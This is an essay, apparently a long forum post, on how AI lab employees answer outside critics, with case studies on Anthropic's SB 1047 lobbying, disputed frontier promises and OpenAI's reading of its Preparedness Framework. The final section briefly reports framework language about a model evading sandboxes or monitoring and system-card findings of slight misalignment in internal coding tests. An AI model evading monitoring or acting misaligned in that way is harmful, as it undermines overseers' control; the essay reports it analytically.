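People can still learn from evidence they judge harshly, though. The Stanford students said that reading both studies had made their views more extreme, and many people have cited this as proof that mixed evidence polarizes. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got similar ratings, with gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points. But they also randomly varied how much evidence for each side people saw, which the original study had not done. Both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence they had read. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that polarization was "real but infrequent".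 An engineer may therefore harshly criticize a paper in a forum comment and still come away slightly more worried.

None of these experiments took place in an AI lab or deliberately introduced a factual error to measure its effect. Participants mostly judged short remarks or summaries from strangers. Lab employees can often open the relevant document or ask a colleague, which should make their judgments more accurate. But many of them chose their employer for moral reasons, so an attack on the lab can feel like an attack on their own judgment. *When Beliefs Yield* reports that resistance to persuasion comes partly from wanting to protect one's identity. It is also unclear who counts as an outsider, since some critics and employees post on the same forums and attend the same happy hours.

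Still, the experiments give reason not to assume that a mistake in a critique led a lab to ignore it, because the lab might have given an accurate version little more attention.

### What lab employees say

Employees who explain why they avoid public argument mostly cite effort and confidentiality. The fullest account dates from 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman posted *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of about twenty requests that included letting outside auditors test the company's models before release and publishing more about its security. He was a friendly critic who began by calling Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety. Two weeks earlier, he had sent most of the list to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who posts in a personal capacity.

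Hatfield-Dodds replied that avoiding misleading statements while keeping secrets took far more effort than people might think. He asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they couldn't reveal anything they had learned from LessWrong and needed an independent public source for every claim. He routinely ran his comments past several colleagues and often rewrote them. He guessed that most of his colleagues stayed out of public argument because it was "absolutely exhausting" and because anyone who misremembered something was "treated as a liar". He wrote that a "loud minority" made the community around AI safety the most hostile environment he spent any time in.

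He was worried about errors by insiders. An employee who considers correcting a critic's mistake has to weigh the chance of making one too, in front of readers who may be unforgiving. Joe Carlsmith was similarly careful. He mentions in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, although he was speaking only for himself.

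Hatfield-Dodds also disputed the requests themselves. He wrote that AI safety didn't yet have recognized auditors or audit standards. Even if it did, someone would have to choose among dozens of applicants, make sure they didn't leak their access, and settle who could say what about the results. He also thought "do more X" generally wasn't useful advice, because staff had usually considered it and judged the current amount the best available tradeoff. He disagreed with "implicit or explicit claims about the facts" on many other points, but didn't say which claims.

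His answer about auditors was specific enough that Stein-Perlman could have proposed a way to select them or argued that the leaks were preventable. The general disagreement about facts left a critic with nothing to correct. A well-disposed critic got that answer even after sharing his list in advance, so hostility and carelessness can't be the only reasons insiders give short answers.

There is less evidence from other labs. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected to a proposal for what a handful of safety researchers could achieve inside a lab. He thought its author was "vastly underestimating the complexity of production systems", the complexity of the companies that build them, and the constraints those companies face. When someone asked why companies hadn't already tried a particular idea, he declined to speculate in public, saying it was tricky to do so. But he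 also wrote that he could suggest improvements to any lab if he had enough internal context.

Shah also considers poor information flow the default in any fast-moving organization of more than a thousand people. An employee who is certain that a critic is wrong about another team may not have heard what that team is doing.

In a similar discussion, an OpenAI employee rejected the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic were untrustworthy, arguing that their leaders had changed their views because the field keeps learning. The employee also said a comment thread wasn't the right place to argue about it and apologized in advance for not replying further. When readers asked where the right place was, the employee mentioned panels, podcasts and Reddit sessions with OpenAI's leaders. One reader then asked for any example of a leader facing a series of questions in those settings that seriously tested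 the company's reasons for opposing regulation.

### The exchange over Ellen's essay

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen published a long essay on LessWrong arguing that Anthropic's founding researchers had been "moderate accelerationists", who sped up AI while giving flawed safety reasons for it. Ellen admitted to skipping many nuances and leaving out some of the good the company had done. Ellen thought the conclusion still held because scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then founding a competitor had done more harm than anything later could make up for.

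An Anthropic employee who had joined the company in 2021 replied briefly that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, but didn't identify any false sentences. The employee named two people they considered unreliable on Anthropic, the journalist Karen Hao and the physicist Max Tegmark, and mentioned broader disagreements, such as whether Anthropic had published any important safety research. The employee found the essay too "one-sided and uncharitable" to say much more, regretted not having the "time or energy" for a detailed response, and cited "a lot of non-public information".

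The reply contains traces of all three explanations. The employee distrusted particular sources, as one would expect from someone who treats errors as evidence. The complaint about charity concerns the critic's intentions, which also mattered most in Hornsey and Imani's experiments. The employee also openly acknowledged the lack of time and the private information. Readers can't tell from the reply which factor weighed most, or which of the essay's claims they should stop believing.

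By contrast, another reader found a definite error in Ellen's essay but didn't use it to dismiss the essay, despite having money in Anthropic. The essay listed Sam Bankman-Fried among Anthropic's first investors. This reader, who was also on that list, pointed out that Bankman-Fried's firm bought its $500 million of shares later. But the reader called this a "nitpick", upvoted the essay, and accepted that on one theory of rational choice it was fair to criticize people who worry about AI for investing in it.

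The employee, too, was more forthcoming when the questions were narrower. In the first reply, the employee mentioned having written down lines that would lead them to quit if Anthropic crossed them. When a reader asked what the lines were, the employee gave examples, including a severe or willful violation of the RSP and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. A critic then questioned how much practical influence the Trust had over the board, citing an article in TIME. The employee replied that the article was materially wrong in several ways and that there had never been a deadline for appointing directors.

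The critic conceded the point about the deadline and apologized for sloppy wording, but had already noted that the article was wrong. The critic wrote that Anthropic seemed to have sought out the article to reassure investors and had then left convenient mistakes uncorrected. The claim that Anthropic sought it out is a guess. But if companies do correct unflattering errors more readily than flattering ones, something other than a concern for accuracy is influencing their corrections.

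### Why critics don't accept private information as an answer

Outsiders can't check information that a lab keeps private. One participant in the 2024 discussion had criticized Anthropic's safety policy, its lobbying on a California bill and its apparent retreat from a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Each time, someone replied that things would look better from the inside, but couldn't say why. The critic conceded that this might be true, but found it "pretty sketchy" for a company doing something so dangerous to rely on that answer.

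Such reassurance has some value as evidence, but how much depends on how often employees would offer it if the private facts were bad. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that employees offer it 80% of the time at a responsible lab and 60% of the time at an irresponsible one. The second figure is high because people who lose faith in a company tend to leave, while those who stay have salaries and friendships to protect. An outsider who initially saw a 50% chance that the lab was responsible would then raise that to only 57%.

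The employee tried to do better than this by writing down the circumstances in which they would quit and promising not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Outsiders can learn more from someone's decision to stay after such promises, but they need to know what the circumstances are, and the employee didn't want to publish the full list. Another commenter asked what would count as a willful violation of the RSP if the version 3 rewrite hadn't.

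Some critics thought the secrecy itself was the problem. Ben Pace suspected that Anthropic's leaders had made the rules strict partly to keep employees out of public debate. Staff had told him they would like to discuss possible improvements to the safety policy with him but weren't allowed to. Anthropic's side replied that everyone involved in setting the rules saw the difficulty of public communication as a drawback, but that confidentiality had to be the default because one incautious person can release what everyone else would hold back, and because harmless facts can reveal sensitive ones.

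Adam Scholl suggested, more bluntly, that Anthropic's staff found arguing in public stressful because the company's plan made little sense, and he summed up the plan as "periodic vibe checks". One reader who basically agreed with him called this an obvious straw man that made his argument easy to dismiss. A moderator considered it unfair, though with a grain of truth. Much of the discussion that followed was about the phrase. Scholl's more interesting underlying point was that Anthropic's tests measured distant proxies for dangerous abilities, and that its policy left the response largely to the judgment of its staff. But he spelled this out only after people had started arguing about the summary.

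Insiders and critics sometimes disagree about whether there was an error. After Hatfield-Dodds complained that people treat honest mistakes as lies, someone asked for examples. One reader cited the claim that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, saying that people had misinterpreted the company's communications and no such commitment existed. Another reader replied that the investor Dustin Moskovitz and the writer Gwern both reported hearing it from Anthropic's chief executive in private. People still dispute whether what they heard amounted to a commitment. An employee who treats this as a proven error and trusts the critics less because of it may be discounting them for a mistake they didn't make.

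### How to tell the explanations apart

Employees mostly attribute their discounting of such critics to limited time and private information, but people rarely notice their own defensiveness and have little reason to admit it. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give lab employees a short critique of their company, with a wrong date in half the copies, and attribute it to either a colleague or an outsider. They would then ask how likely each of the other claims was to be true. Only some of those claims would come with the relevant document attached.

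| What researchers could vary or observe | If errors serve as evidence | If insiders are defensive | If time and secrecy are the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong date in the critique | Only uncheckable claims lose credibility | Checkable claims lose credibility too | Staff stop reading or don't reply |
| A colleague or an outsider as the author | The error costs both about the same | The error costs the outsider more | Little difference |
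| An error in an article that praises the lab | Staff trust the writer less | Staff overlook it | Staff rarely bother to correct it |
| Paid time to check, and permission to discuss the results | Staff judge each claim they can check on its merits | Much of the discount remains | Detailed answers replace short dismissals |

Researchers comparing how employees respond to colleagues and outsiders would have to tell participants that both writers had seen the same material. A colleague usually knows more, so employees would otherwise have good reason to trust a colleague's unsupported claims. Participants might also judge more fairly than usual if they guessed the purpose of the study.

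Even without a lab's cooperation, outsiders could study how it treats errors that flatter it, by collecting articles with known mistakes and asking the journalists which corrections the company had requested. Another test would be to briefly praise a lab's achievements and see whether its employees become more willing to believe a critic who has just got a date wrong. If they do, the date can't have been their only reason for doubt. In Thürmer and McCrea's experiments, people argued less against outside criticism after they had been given a chance to affirm their group.

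## Which parts of a critique are facts, and which are standards?

An insider who wants to judge a critique claim by claim must first work out what kind of claim each sentence makes. Readers found this hard with a long LessWrong post that Mikhail Samin published in November 2025, six months after he retracted his post about ASL-4. He argued that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless it changes its governance. He cited its leaders' public statements, its lobbying on several AI laws, changes to the RSP, and some new claims from unnamed sources. He asked employees to consider quitting work on AI capabilities or pressing for stronger governance.

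Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI employee who still had about two-thirds of his wealth in its shares, agreed that the post contained evidence of "various shady things" and that someone should collect it in one place. But he found it very hard to tell Samin's evidence from his inferences, or the standards he stated from those he only implied. Ngo advised people to treat the post roughly as a compilation of links and mostly ignore the story Samin built around them.

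### Six sentences

Samin had promised to correct any factual mistake that readers pointed out, and Ngo's complaint didn't identify one. When Samin pressed him for examples, Ngo listed six sentences. He had the same worry about all six, but they need different changes.

| Samin's claim, paraphrased | Kind of claim | What would help a reader judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, knew that a bill he criticized would not affect small companies. | Inference about what someone knew | Clark's explanation, or evidence that he had read the relevant clause |
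| Anthropic behaved a little better than its rivals only to look good to its own staff. | Inference about motive | Accounts from people involved in the decisions |
| Anthropic is now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. | Comparison without a measure | A measure |
| Anthropic tells investors it can do what OpenAI does at a tenth of the cost. | Factual claim | The pitch, or a named source for it |
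| Its early policy positions probably had to do with attracting money and talent. | Inference, labeled as one | The reasoning behind "probably" |
| Its mission is not really compatible with pausing. | Interpretation of a legal text | The text, which Samin quotes |

Anthropic's legal purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Samin stressed "develop", but a defender of the company could stress "responsibly".

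A serious charge can depend on one of these inferences. Clark had written that fines under New York's RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI, posed "a real risk to smaller companies". Samin pointed out that the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who wrote it, called parts of Clark's thread misleading. Samin also accused Clark of lying. The threshold is good evidence that Clark's statement was wrong, but the statement was a lie only if Clark knew it was wrong. As head of policy, Clark plausibly knew the bill's main threshold, but a reader who doubts this can accept everything else in the passage.

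Ngo spent most time on the comparison with OpenAI. He found it superficially plausible, since both companies sell products. But they might differ greatly in how they divide staff, computing power and executives' time between commerce and other work, or in how much prestige each kind of work carries. Ngo couldn't tell whether Samin knew anything about these differences or was making only the superficial claim. An outsider can't measure most of them, but could compare something public, such as the share of job openings in sales. The comparison also depends on a standard Samin didn't state, that a safety-minded lab shouldn't focus so much on commerce. In the discussion of Ellen's essay, an Anthropic employee had suggested that commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy.

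Ngo wanted Samin to make fewer claims, support them solidly, and only then discuss what to infer from them. He hoped that everyone acting in good faith could then recognize that "Anthropic violated clear and desirable standard X". So he was asking Samin to state his standards, not to remove them. He admitted that this made criticism harder, and he sympathized with Samin's frustration that people seemed to trust Anthropic naively.

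### Can a blunt verdict be accurate?

Samin replied that a conclusion can be truthful without being nuanced, and that "untrustworthy" may be a fair description of a whole system even if it has many parts. Ngo answered that people mostly need blunt conclusions when they are attacking an opponent. He thought "untrustworthy" relied on an unstated yes-or-no standard, and he wanted to know whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other labs, with companies in general or with people in general.

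Samin is right that a verdict can be both short and accurate. An engineer can call a bridge "unsafe," and anyone who doubts it can look up how much weight the bridge is supposed to carry. "Untrustworthy" needs a similar test. One reader suggested asking whether people could rely on Anthropic, as they rely on a person, not to break a promise without telling those who received it why it no longer applies. Readers can apply that test to the ASL-4 case, for example, by deciding whether an explanation in a changelog was enough.

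Samin also defended adding interpretation to the facts, arguing that an employee who has a detailed explanation for every incident may never ask how likely the whole collection would be if the company deserved trust. This reasoning is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a post reports five independent incidents, each 1.5 times as likely at an untrustworthy company as at a trustworthy one. Together they are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as likely at an untrustworthy company, which would raise a reader's suspicion from 50% to 88%. If one incident turns out to be false, the other four still raise it to about 84%.

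The calculation is invalid if the critic spent months looking for bad incidents and left out the good ones, because that search would turn up five at almost any large company. It is also invalid if several incidents rest on one misread document, since a single correction would remove them all. A reader can check for these problems only if the critic lists the incidents separately and gives the source of each.

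### Taking one accusation apart

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let the state sue them if the plans were inadequate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Samin claimed that Anthropic had "lobbied hard to water down the bill", had "attempted to kill it", and had done better than other AI companies only because of internal pressure. An Anthropic employee marked these three claims "complicated, false, and false".

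The employee explained only the first mark, saying that Anthropic's proposals would have replaced a strong bill that couldn't succeed with a weaker one that could. A skeptical reader asked how the company could be so sure, and whether strong support from one of the three or so major labs would have improved the original bill's chances. The employee replied that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of specific context.

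Anthropic's letters about the bill are public, so readers can check some of this. In July, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair that it did not support the bill as it stood. It asked legislators to drop a planned state regulator. It also wanted to stop the state from acting before any harm had occurred, except when a company failed to write, publish or follow a safety plan, made false statements about the plan, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It promised its support only if legislators made all the changes it proposed, and they made many of them. In August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It said it wasn't certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign.

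The July letter contradicts two statements in Samin's longer account of the lobbying. He wrote that Anthropic opposed "any form of pre-harm enforcement whatsoever" and that it opposed a requirement to develop safety plans. In fact it proposed to keep the requirement, while leaving the contents of the plan to each company, and to keep the three exceptions. Samin was right about something more important. Anthropic didn't want the state to judge whether a plan was good enough until something had gone badly wrong. The accusation can be rewritten around that point:

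| Part | Rewritten claim | What Anthropic could concede | What it could contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | In July 2024 Anthropic opposed SB 1047 as drafted and asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalize inadequate safety plans before a catastrophe. In August it told the governor the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but did not ask him to sign. | All of it | The emphasis, since it also wanted penalties for companies that lied about their plans |
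| Inference | The changes made the bill weaker, and Anthropic's lukewarm letter made a veto more likely. | That the bill became weaker | That the original could have become law, or that a warmer letter would have swayed Newsom |
| Standard | A company that warns of catastrophe ought to back enforceable safety rules even when it dislikes some details. | That regulation is needed | That detailed rules help when nobody yet knows which precautions work |
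| Verdict | Anthropic did less for SB 1047 than its own warnings called for. | That it could have backed the final bill more clearly | That caution about a flawed bill was a failure |

The rewritten version omits the two claims that the employee called false, because they need evidence of their own. Samin's evidence that Anthropic tried to kill the bill is a set of amendments that would have touched on every committee's area, giving each one a chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark called this "a cynical procedural move". Anthropic could admit that the amendments would have had this effect but deny that this was their purpose. Samin relies on unnamed sources for the claim about internal pressure. Omitting both claims makes the accusation less dramatic but harder for the employee to attack.

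Samin was also right that Anthropic's August letter left its position out of the subject line, which gave only the bill's number and sponsor. Guides to lobbying in California advise people to state their position there, and Anthropic had done so in July with "Support if Amended". Samin concluded that the governor's staff would not have counted the August letter as support. He may be right, but the omission wasn't necessarily a tactic, since the letter was not an outright endorsement.

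When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill's disclosure requirements and criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. An employee could cite this as proof that the company had objected to the earlier bill's method, not to regulation itself. A critic could reply that Anthropic waited for a law that required less of it. Their disagreement would be about how demanding a law has to be before a company deserves credit for supporting it, since both accept the same account of what Anthropic did.

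### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Sometimes people also disagree about the facts. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and they have repeated the charge since.

Critics often cite Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gave "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" as the company's reason for generally not publishing capabilities research. The essay also said that Anthropic had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, held it back for safety research, and begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. A reader could reasonably see a policy in that, but Anthropic probably didn't think it was making a commitment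 about the frontier. It wrote in the same essay that it needed frontier models for its research and that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" about safety standards in the near future.

The stronger evidence comes from private conversations. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post, quotes the investor Dustin Moskovitz's impression from Dario Amodei that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern spoke with Amodei in late October 2022 and came away with a similar but more detailed impression, that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give the public access only to its second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first.

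Evan Hubinger recalls that before he joined Anthropic, he never had the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He understood its strategy was to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work and to think carefully about when to release models. Other employees told Ray Arnold, a LessWrong moderator, that staying behind the frontier might have been a priority in practice a couple of years earlier but was "never an explicit commitment". But one critic reported that a staff member said confidently that the idea was widespread in 2022. Another person remembered an employee describing a plan to stay 18 or 24 months behind, but the employee later denied saying this.

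These are recollections of conversations, and recollections can become more definite as people repeat them. Samin's post originally presented a statement about staying near the front of the pack but not at the actual front as a quotation from an Anthropic employee. It came from a comment by Arnold on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2023 essay, and Arnold had written that an employee told him "something like" it. After a reader pointed this out, Samin checked with Arnold, removed the quotation and apologized. The correction removed one piece of evidence but did not affect the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern.

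Even a recording of Amodei's conversations might not settle the argument, because "commitment" both describes what someone said and implies what they now owe. One commenter observed that it is often hard to tell a current intention from a commitment that extreme events could override, or from a solemn vow. Another suggested that labs should make changeable commitments, which they would keep until they publicly announced a change. Whether the release of Claude 3 broke anything depends on which of these Anthropic had made:

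| What Anthropic might have meant | Did the release break it? |
|---|---|
| A preference: "We would rather not speed up the race." | No, if the preference was sincere. |
| An intention: "We don't plan to release a model that beats the best available." | No, though people who relied on it could expect to hear about a change of plan. |
| A changeable commitment: "We won't release such a model unless we first announce a new policy." | Yes, unless Anthropic announced the change beforehand. |
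| A promise: "We won't release such a model." | Yes, unless the people it promised had agreed, or circumstances were extreme enough to excuse it. |

The last two answers also assume that Claude 3 advanced the frontier "meaningfully", which some commenters doubted.

People who agree on Amodei's exact words could still disagree about which row applies. Some think a promise requires an explicit undertaking, and on that view the critics infer too much from a few impressions and a line in an essay. But the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who deliberately assures another person that they will do something, knowing that the other wants this assurance, generally owes it to them to follow through, whatever words they used. On Scanlon's view, it would matter a great deal whether Amodei meant to reassure Moskovitz. The possibilities Arnold listed were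 listeners reading too much into Amodei's remarks, poor communication, a change of mind, deliberate vagueness and lying. He thought even poor communication was serious when a company was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

A careful critic could write that two people say Amodei led them to expect that Anthropic wouldn't release frontier-advancing models, and that Anthropic later released models it described as the best available. The critic could then argue that a company ought to correct such an expectation before acting against it. Readers could judge that complaint without settling what counts as a commitment. Anthropic could answer it by showing that it told Moskovitz about a change, or by explaining why it didn't have to.

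### What did labs promise the UK?

The same confusion arose over a more official announcement. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that leading labs had "committed to sharing their models before deployment" at the Bletchley Park AI summit the previous November. After a reader on a forum asked for evidence of this commitment, the Center amended the sentence to attribute the claim to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who had announced that governments and labs would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released".

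Sunak's wording is vaguer, since companies can work with a government on testing without handing over every model. Officials did believe they had some kind of agreement. The institute (AISI) referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley", and China Daily quotes its chair, Ian Hogarth, as writing that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". But Hogarth's statement could mean either that the companies promised to submit their models or only that they endorsed a standard for how testing should work.

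A defender of the newsletter's account concluded that the labs had probably made a verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that accusing them of breaking specific written commitments would be incorrect. He also thought that labs with a good answer would have given it when journalists asked. The person who raised the question thought labs had some duty to correct false beliefs about their commitments, but that this could be hard during negotiations with governments. By June, the institute had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

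### How far can facts and values come apart?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that moral writers move without explanation from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be. His point applies to critiques of labs. The fact that Anthropic deleted a sentence from its policy doesn't by itself show whether it did wrong. The critic needs a further premise, such as that companies ought to announce such deletions.

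An Anthropic employee raised the same gap in the discussion of Samin's post. The employee declined to debate whether humanity "should" be facing such high risks from AI, because it obviously was, and thought arguments that started from an ideal world were useless. They judged the company against the available alternatives, and said most people they talked to believed the situation would be worse without Anthropic. They agreed with some of the facts in Samin's post but strongly disagreed with their framing and implications. Samin replied that most of his post didn't depend on an ideal world. He was judging Anthropic by ordinary honesty, and although he could imagine a case for working at a lab that was honest about the danger, he didn't think Anthropic was.

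Critics can't always separate facts from standards, because some words describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call the concepts these words express "thick", and Bernard Williams's examples in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) include courage, treachery, brutality and promise. Whether an act was treacherous depends on what happened, but calling it treacherous also gives people a reason to condemn it. Many words used in disputes about labs are similarly thick, including "lied", "backpedaled", "watered down" and "untrustworthy".

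Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that words like these often can't be split into a neutral description and a separate expression of disapproval. If "cruel" just meant "causing great pain", surgeons who operated before anesthesia would all have been cruel. And a person can be cruel without causing obvious pain, for instance by leading a gifted young person astray to stop them from fulfilling their talent. A speaker has to understand what is bad about cruelty to apply the word correctly.

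"Untrustworthy" is also hard to separate into a fact and a standard. Suppose a critic defines it neutrally as "often changes its policies". A lab that revises its rules every month, with ample notice and good reasons, fits this definition but may deserve trust. The definition also misses a lab that never changes its rules but ignores them in private, which deserves no trust. A better definition would have to mention what people who rely on the lab can reasonably expect, which is another evaluation.

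Putnam still thought that distinguishing facts from values was useful for particular purposes. He objected to treating the distinction as absolute and placing values beyond rational argument. Critics need only the limited distinction he accepted to describe an incident in words the lab would accept, and then argue separately that it deserves the harsher word. Samin could have written that Clark's statement about small companies conflicted with the bill's threshold, and then explained why he thought Clark knew it.

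Standards also depend on beliefs about facts. One commenter suspected that people disagreed about Anthropic mainly because they disagreed about the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. A compromise that looks sensible to someone who puts the chance at 1% can look unforgivable to someone who puts it at 50%. Two such readers may accept every fact in a critique and share a general rule, for example that companies shouldn't impose large risks on the public without its consent. They would still reach opposite verdicts, and more research on the company's conduct wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

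### What a critique loses without its standards

Separating the parts of a critique limits the damage from an error. An employee who knows that one of the three claims in the original SB 1047 accusation is false may reject the whole sentence. With the rewritten version, the employee has to say which part is wrong and still answer the others. The critic can also correct one part without seeming to abandon the rest. If Samin had divided his first post this way in May 2025, he could have withdrawn his claim about the ASL-4 thresholds and kept his accurate observation about Anthropic's web page.

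But a critic who takes the advice too far will publish a list of events with no apparent significance. "Anthropic's August letter did not ask the governor to sign" is accurate, but most readers would wonder why the critic mentioned it. Insiders would often supply their employer's explanation, which is the habit Samin was trying to break. Choosing which events to list also requires a standard, and readers can't challenge that standard if the critic doesn't state it.

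Stating the standard can also give employees something to act on. One reader of Samin's post thought it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders were plotting to deceive their staff, and much more likely that they meant well but sometimes held biased beliefs, described events in self-serving ways, or failed to oversee employees who cared less about safety. The reader hoped outside critics would help answer narrower questions, such as which people inside could be trusted to run a project competently with safety in mind, and what persistent biases affected a particular part of the company. Samin said this was closer to his own view than another commenter's summary of it. An engineer can't do much with the verdict that Anthropic is untrustworthy except resign or ignore it. But if a critic argues that Anthropic should announce every withdrawn commitment on its public web page, and names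 one that is missing, the engineer can ask the page's maintainers to add it.

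## When a company says its critic is wrong, is it correcting or deflecting?

A critic who separates facts from standards can still get an answer to the wrong part. Evan Hubinger's reply to Mikhail Samin about ASL-4 corrected a real mistake but left the withdrawn promise unanswered, so it worked partly as a deflection whether or not he meant it to. Readers can't see a company's intentions, but they can ask four questions about its reply:

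1. Does it address the critique's central claim?
2. Does it supply evidence that outsiders can check?
3. Does the company later change what the critic objected to?
4. Does the company also correct errors that flatter it?

Readers can apply the first two tests on the day a reply appears. The third takes months or years and is easy to misread, because a company that was right has no reason to change anything, and one that was wrong may change for unrelated reasons. The fourth concerns the company's habits more than any one reply. A company that objects only to mistakes that make it look bad may be right every time, but its silence about a favorable article is no evidence that the article is accurate.

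### OpenAI and the missing condition

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the company's two danger levels. Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that makes labs follow their own published frameworks. The group argued that the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

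The disputed rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI wrote, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". The only other condition in the entry is "large-scale internal deployment". One of the dangers listed in the next column is that a model could get past OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI wrote that this could happen "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

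OpenAI says the condition in the danger column also governs the safeguard column. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the rule did not apply.

The table's layout gives this reading some support. OpenAI headed the last column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular danger, and this one doesn't arise without autonomy. A second table requires a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. That requirement would add little for cybersecurity if the High rating were enough by itself. But it would still matter for biology, where the first table has no misalignment rule, so it is consistent with either reading. OpenAI also attached a condition to the disputed entry, "for large-scale internal deployment", and could have added autonomy there too.

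Zach Stein-Perlman, an outsider, summarized the new framework in April 2025, long before anyone had a stake in how its table was read. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability and added the word "probably". That hedge seems about right, since the plain reading favors the Midas Project but a careful reader could have had doubts.

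OpenAI had raised the problem before the complaint became news. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating was enough. It promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions. OpenAI deserves some credit for volunteering this, but it announced the narrower reading in the same document that relied on it, although the law would have let it amend the framework openly and give its reasons.

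Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode objected on X that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Calvin wrote that he had read the documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later account from the Midas Project's side, Gallagher adds that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the wording clear.

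OpenAI's reply passes the first test. If the condition applies, OpenAI didn't break its rule, and the complaint fails. OpenAI also conceded the factual half of the complaint, writing in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous and so could not prevent harm in the way a proper safeguards report would need. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about whether the safeguards were required.

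The reply is weaker on the second test. OpenAI stated what it had meant by the rule but offered no drafts or internal guidance from 2025 to support this. Its evidence about autonomy was also indirect, since it relied on its own experts' judgment and on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well models complete command-line tasks. OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy.

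OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but on autonomy it treated a lack of evidence for the capability as sufficient. Applying the same caution to both might well have required the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still making progress on difficult security tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". That falls short of an undirected attack, but it makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out. The Midas Project made a similar argument, noting that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

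Fortune changed its headline to note that OpenAI disputed the allegation, and updated the story to explain that OpenAI had used the system card to clarify wording it considered ambiguous. These changes were fair to OpenAI, but they didn't show that the Midas Project had made a factual error.

### What followed the complaint

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No enforcement action over the release has become public, so no regulator or court has settled which reading is right.

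OpenAI applied its own reading to the next models. In its March system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, it again reported no evidence of long-range autonomy. It added as a reason that similar models it had monitored at work inside the company had trouble staying coherent and keeping to a goal. It reached the same conclusion in April in *GPT-5.5*, although tests on internal coding work suggested that the new model was slightly more misaligned in most categories. It found no evidence of severe misalignment. OpenAI did not reword the rule in either discussion.

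On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices met the new laws. This is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, and it does not contain the disputed rule. In it, OpenAI commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" that reduce risks to acceptable levels. The company still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

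A critic who caught OpenAI breaking the misalignment rule today would therefore find it harder to argue that the company had also broken SB 53. There is no evidence that the complaint caused this change. The new document is also used to comply with European rules, and Anthropic had already adopted a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher criticized as much thinner than its RSP. Still, OpenAI did not clarify the disputed promise before changing which promises the state can most easily enforce.

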